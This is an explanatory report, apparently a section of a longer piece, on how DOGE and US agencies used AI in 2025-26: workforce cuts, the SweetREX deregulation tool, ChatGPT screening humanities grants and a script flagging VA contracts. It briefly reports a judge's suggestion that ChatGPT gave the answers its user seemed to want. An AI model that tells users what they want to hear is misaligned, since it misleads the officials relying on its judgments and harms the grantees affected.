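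By the end of the year GSA was describing its own progress in similar terms. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) reported that in August the agency had launched USAi, a shared platform on which agencies could compare AI models before buying them. GSA had also worked to speed up security approval for commercial AI tools. Its staff were testing chatbots for common questions and using AI to help draft market research, with the aim of raising "employee productivity". GSA had just lost more than a third of its workforce, but it did not claim that AI had taken over their work, which would have been an obvious success to advertise.

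### Bessent and the tax agency

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly connected AI to staff cuts. In May 2025, Democrats in Congress argued that a smaller Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would collect less tax. Bessent disagreed and said the agency could improve collections "through smarter IT, through this AI boom", according to The Star's *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025). He expected collections to remain very robust.

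This is a testable claim that the IRS could do as well or better with fewer people. In a letter on audits published by the Senate Finance Committee, senators objected that Congress was considering a 37% cut in IRS technology funding while hearing that AI would substitute for experienced staff. Lower spending on technology makes it harder to believe that AI could quickly replace skilled auditors, though it does not rule out better technology, since Bessent thought much of the old budget was unnecessary.

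The Treasury's list of its AI projects, published in early 2026, offers him little support. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* counted 61 uses at the IRS, up from 49 a year earlier. A search for "collections" and "enforcement" found nothing, although the previous year's list had included a collections chatbot. Two tools already in use had some role in detecting fraud, so AI may have helped bring in money through work that wasn't labelled as collections or enforcement.

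The IRS had not yet deployed some of the more ambitious tools, including one that would route scanned mail to the right department as part of a plan to stop processing paper by hand. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, called the goal of mostly paperless processing "unattainable" for 2026, because vendor problems had sent most paper returns back to employees. The IRS was using more AI by then, but the list does not show that AI was doing the work of the tax staff who had left.

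### How the workforce shrank

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that the number of civilian employees at 22 major agencies fell 11.3%, from about 2.27 million in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026. The Department of Education lost 45.6% of its staff, GSA 36.8% and the Treasury 26.1%, while Homeland Security lost less than 1%.

About 378,000 people left these agencies and 127,000 joined. GAO broke down the departures by route:

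| How employees left | Number | Share |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary retirement or resignation | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation (the buyout) | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Early retirement linked to layoffs or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal or removal, including expired temporary jobs | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Reduction in force | 6,331 | 1.7% |
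| Other, including transfers and deaths | 13,487 | 3.6% |

OPM counted about 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires in 2025, with 154,000 people taking the buyout, according to FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. GAO's overall numbers are higher, probably because they include temporary employees and transfers between agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose broader measure includes the Postal Service, put federal employment at 2,683,000 in February 2026, which The Washington Times (2026) reported was the smallest federal workforce since 1966.

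Sources disagree about how freely people left. An OPM spokesperson told Axios' *Charted* (2026) that the buyout was "fully voluntary, full stop". *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the cuts, attributes the departures partly to "pressure campaigns". A senior GSA official told Stein and colleagues in February 2025 that DOGE wanted to make federal buildings so unpleasant that people would leave. Even if an employee chose to resign under those conditions, the resignation does not show that the job was unnecessary.

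Under the buyout, OPM offered most of the workforce the same terms, and employees decided whether to leave. Agencies therefore did not choose most of those who left based on whether AI could do their work. OPM also made the offer on 28 January 2025, before GSA had given its chatbot to the first 150 users.

None of the accounts from GSA, OPM and the Treasury shows AI doing the work of the employees who left. They do not compare the same service before and after the cuts, or separate the effect of AI from the effects of using overtime and contractors and of stopping some work altogether.

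OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is an enthusiast for AI. He began the job in July 2025 by announcing that a third of OPM's staff would leave, and he wanted to "lean into" the technology, according to Talcott (2025), in *Q&A*. A year later GAO (2026) reported that OPM had lost 35% of its staff and that 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service. OPM's inspector general warned of immediate gaps in the agency's capacity to operate. AI may have narrowed those gaps, but it had not closed them.

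Kupor said publicly in 2026 that AI would help staff. In May he said it would not completely replace federal workers and that OPM was encouraging employees to use technology to make their own processes more efficient. Basch (2026), in *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*, reported these remarks alongside Kupor's plans to recruit. In *This Time Is Different*, an essay on the OPM website, Kupor argues that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but concedes that nobody knows for certain whether AI will do the same. His argument is about the whole economy and does not establish how many people the government needs.

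### Who would control an automated government?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) that AI would create a different danger if it worked well enough to replace large numbers of civil servants. They described the civil service as ballast. A president's order often has little effect until thousands of employees change what they do, and those employees use their own judgment. If AI did their work, a president could change the government's behavior by editing the AI's instructions. A single change to a prompt could make a welfare program favor one group or direct a regulator toward a particular company.

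The reply is that elected leaders are supposed to direct the bureaucracy, and Musk complained that officials had obstructed Trump. Schneier and Sanders partly agree, writing that AI could in theory let new leaders "swiftly implement the wishes of its electorate". Slow officials can hold up a lawful policy that people voted for, and the delay isn't more democratic just because a human caused it.

But the reply works only for lawful orders, and employees sometimes stop a president's appointees from ignoring laws Congress enacted. The TTS employee who cited the Privacy Act to Shedd was doing this on a small scale. Shedd had to answer in front of his staff, and a reporter later published his answer. If a program had connected the databases when told to, there would have been no objection and no publicity.

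Engineers could build some of these checks into the software. An agency could require several people to approve any change to an AI's instructions, keep a public record of changes and let auditors test the results. Courts might find such a system easier to correct than a large office, because one edit would apply their ruling everywhere. So the danger depends heavily on who can change the instructions and who can see them. M-25-21 asks for independent review of high-impact AI, but the agency using the system also decides whether to accept its risks.

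Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, argued in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) that AI only had to look like a plausible substitute for long enough to remove the people it was meant to replace, even if it did not work at all. Bessent's testimony fits this argument fairly well, since he used the promise of AI to defend cuts before the tools existed. The workforce figures fit it less well, because most of the people who left took a buyout, retired or resigned, and the administration did not need to persuade anyone that a machine could do their jobs.

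## How did DOGE use AI to choose grants, contracts and rules to cut?

DOGE staff used large language models to pick housing regulations, humanities grants and Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cut. In each case, the model went through many documents one at a time and recommended what to cut, and officials were supposed to check its recommendations. Leaked code, released slides and sworn testimony show how all three efforts worked. There is no good evidence that AI also picked which federal employees left in 2025.

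### Rules: SweetREX

In 2020, Trump's first administration used AI to find outdated language and defunct provisions in health regulations. DOGE built SweetREX for the more ambitious job described in the November 2024 op-ed. It named the tool after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who until recently had been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. SweetREX ran mainly on Google's Gemini models, according to WIRED reporting quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government*.

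DOGE staff pitched the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later obtained the slides and a guide for reviewers through the Freedom of Information Act, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. The released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, sets out the procedure:

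1. The software takes one section of a regulation and fetches the statutes cited as its legal authority. It gives both to the model, with more than 8,000 words of instructions.
2. The model judges whether a statute requires the section, and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Its answer and reasons fill one row of a spreadsheet.
3. Program staff mark whether they agree, or exclude the section from the exercise. Lawyers review the result.
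4. The software drafts a proposed repeal, which lawyers edit and send to the White House office that reviews regulations.
5. After the public has commented, the software groups similar arguments. Staff choose which of them belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

The instructions contain nine criteria for flagging a rule. Seven correspond to the classes in Trump's February 2025 order on deregulation, and DOGE added the other two, for rules that merely repeat a statute and rules that classify people by race. A model can check whether a rule repeats its statute by comparing the two texts. Another criterion is whether a rule's costs outweigh its benefits, which a model can't determine from a statute, and the slides list only legal texts as the model's inputs.

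The spreadsheet's main column also departs from the op-ed. It covers whether a section is "statutorily required", while Musk and Ramaswamy wanted to repeal rules that Congress had not authorized. Congress authorizes many rules that it does not require, because it often lets agencies decide what rules a program needs.

DOGE made some allowance for this in a separate presentation dated 1 July 2025. The Washington Post obtained the presentation, and JL (2025) reposted the newspaper's report in *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government*. DOGE estimated that the law required 38% of regulations, agencies needed another 12%, and the remaining 50%, about 100,000 of roughly 200,000 rules, could be deleted. It claimed this would bring a gain of $3.3 trillion a year, or around a tenth of US economic output. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors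 deregulation, thought the estimate looked "logically flawed".

### Deletion as the default

The reviewer guide states that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Under the guide, an employee who wants to keep a section the model would delete should write three or four sentences on why it is essential, while about one sentence is enough to delete a section the model would keep.

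This approach has some merit. Voters had elected a president who promised to deregulate, and if nobody at an agency can defend a rule in four sentences, the agency may not need it. Reviewers could also defend a rule on practical grounds, even if no statute required it.

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports regulation, objected in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that DOGE treated the model's recommendations as "presumptively correct". Opposing a deletion also took more work than proposing one. An employee who disagreed with 500 deletions would have to write up to 2,000 sentences, while one who wanted 500 extra deletions would write 500. Under time pressure, mistaken deletions are therefore more likely to get through review than mistaken decisions to keep a rule. The law instead puts the burden on the agency repealing a rule, which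 must give a reasoned explanation for the change.

### The 93% labor saving

DOGE claimed that its tool would save 93% of the labor of repealing a rule. Press accounts differ on what the 93% figure measured. FedScoop reported that the time needed to review more than 100,000 public comments would fall from 36 hours to 2.4 hours. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* put the time for that many comments at under half an hour.

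The slide gives average hours "per regulatory section" for four tasks: researching the statute, drafting the proposal, analyzing comments and drafting the final rule. With AI, lawyers' time falls from 30 hours to 1.2. Of that time, comment analysis falls from 10 hours to 12 minutes, which fits Jacobin's account. FedScoop's totals include another 6 hours without AI and 1.2 with it, presumably for policy staff.

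On this reading, the figures are consistent. Cutting the time per rule from 36 hours to 2.4 saves 33.6 hours, or 93%. At 36 hours each, 100,000 rules would take 3.6 million hours, which is the total in the July presentation. At 2.4 hours each, they would take 240,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, DOGE was promising to reduce 1,800 years of one person's work to 120.

The inputs to DOGE's estimate are much less reliable than its arithmetic. A lawyer who read 100,000 comments in 10 hours would spend about a third of a second on each. Ten hours is more believable as an average, since one repeal can cover many sections and many proposals attract few comments, but the slides give no measurements to support it. The slides also label the comment and final-rule steps "August 1" and "Sept 1", apparently the launch dates of the tools for those steps. If so, DOGE estimated the savings on two-thirds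 of the lawyers' hours before those tools were ready.

A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even for rules the department wanted out quickly. If the official is right, AI could save more hours than DOGE claimed. But DOGE would also have badly underestimated the existing work, which makes its estimate that a lawyer could do it properly in 12 minutes with AI hard to trust.

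### What happened to the rules

DOGE reported that HUD had used the tool to complete "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks. These decisions were entries in a spreadsheet and did not themselves repeal any rules. DOGE also claimed that the tool had written all deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the Post could not confirm this.

A HUD employee who took part told the Post that in a couple of places the model had wrongly identified a regulation as going beyond its statute. "The AI read the language wrong," the employee said. The employee noticed these mistakes, but one reviewer's memory of a few mistakes can't establish an error rate.

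James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, defended the creative use of AI as "one logical strategy" for making progress on deregulation within a president's limited term. White House spokesman Harrison Fields said that "all options are being explored" and that nobody had approved a single plan. HUD's spokesperson said the aim was to add to staff's judgment, not replace it.

Burnham's point about time is a good argument for automated drafting. People involved in the effort told the Post that agencies lacked the staff to write the notices required for repeals, partly because of DOGE's own job cuts.

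DOGE wanted agencies to finish by 20 January 2026, but no public count shows them close to 100,000 repeals by then. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop it was unclear whether HUD had changed any rule because of SweetREX, and HUD left the tool off its inventory of AI uses. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, claimed $211.8 billion in savings from deregulation in fiscal 2025. That figure is an estimate of costs avoided, not a count of rules repealed or a measure of AI's contribution.

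### Humanities grants

In April 2025 DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. The government said it was carrying out Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and reducing discretionary spending. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled for them in May 2026.

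McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* uses emails, spreadsheets and the depositions of two DOGE staffers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, to reconstruct how NEH grants were chosen for termination. NEH employees had already rated grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to end among those the employees had marked "not applicable".

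For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. McMahon suggested that it may have been giving the answers Fox seemed to want. The question asked whether a project related to diversity "at all", and that wording alone could explain many of these answers, since almost any project about people or culture does.

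Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and Cavanaugh testified that the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough. Fox also defended some of the results. He said a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalized female voices. So a human reviewer who shared Fox's view of DEI would have ended that grant too.

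Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, had legal authority over its grants, but he did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. On 1 April he told Fox that DOGE should spare any grant whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

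ChatGPT's role became public only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered it to disclose more, it produced about 3,700 others.

### The ruling

McMahon held that DOGE had no authority to end the grants, because Congress gave the power over NEH funding to the agency's chairperson, not to DOGE. She also held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. By her count, the government ended 1,057 grants purely because it thought they expressed a DEI viewpoint. The free speech ruling did not depend on whether ChatGPT had classified the grants correctly.

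The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

The government's better argument was that it does not have to subsidize every kind of speech. McMahon accepted this where Congress sets a program's limits. But Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture, so DOGE was penalizing some of the work Congress had asked for.

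The decision is more open to challenge on whether McMahon's court could hear the case. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some disputes over canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the government. McMahon ruled that those orders did not apply to constitutional claims like these. She is a trial judge and the law is unsettled, so an appeals court could disagree.

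### Veterans' contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer and startup founder with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE's work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March 2025. He told ProPublica, which obtained his code, that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the 30 days that Trump's February order allowed. On his second day, he finished the first version of a program to review them, using AI to help write the code.

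The program gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value. It then used the same text to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's term for one that the VA could cancel. The prompt told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag DEI work and services that VA staff could provide themselves. ProPublica noted in a separate analysis that the prompt did not define DEI or core medical work.

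The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued around 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had failed to extract any details from that contract and classified the work as administrative anyway.

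DOGE staff revised the prompt in response to mistakes, but ProPublica found that these corrections dealt only with contracts the model should have flagged and had not. Correcting only that kind of mistake tends to make a model flag too many contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said agency experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". But many VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff had only 255 characters to justify a contract.

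By June 2025 the VA had reported canceling nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on Lavingia's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. The overlap does not prove that the program caused those cancellations. The VA had rejected, or not yet acted on, at least 1,400 of the program's suggestions, so human review may have stopped many mistakes. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

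Lavingia later told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed the program's shortcomings on a lack of time and the older models available at the VA. He acknowledged that contractors might do some of the flagged work better than VA staff, and that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from hiring replacements for them. He had published the code with Musk's approval, so outsiders could check it. DOGE dismissed him after he gave an interview about his work to the magazine *Fast Company*.

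### What a better model would fix

Several of these mistakes came from weak models. A model from late 2026 could read every contract in full, look up its value in a public database and recognize that ceiling lifts protect patients. It would also misread fewer statutes. Using such a model for a first pass over 200,000 regulations would be a sensible way to decide which ones lawyers should examine.

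A better model might prompt Fox to define DEI, or flag that "at all" would cover nearly everything, but he would still have to choose the definition, which largely determines which grants end. Someone would also have to set the values SweetREX uses to weigh costs against benefits.

Human review could get worse as models improve. A reviewer who has seen the model get 500 sections right has less reason to read the next one carefully. Agencies could guard against this by requiring equal justification for keeping and deleting a section, and by having lawyers check a random sample without seeing the model's answers. DOGE published no such test for any of the three tools.

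Goodwin and Salem raised another legal problem, which is that an agency cannot tell what factors influenced a commercial model's output. The agency may unknowingly rely on a prejudice the model learned from its training data. Courts cannot see into human officials' minds either, so they examine the reasons and the process behind a decision. A lawyer who checks the model's reading of a statute and independently agrees with it can give such reasons. McDonald couldn't do so at the NEH, because he did not believe some of the reasons on the list.

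DOGE had no power to cancel the NEH's grants, and better AI would not have changed that. A more accurate classifier would only have helped the government find the viewpoints it disliked. SweetREX was easier to defend legally, at least on paper, because HUD's own staff made the decisions and most repeals would still have to go through public comment.
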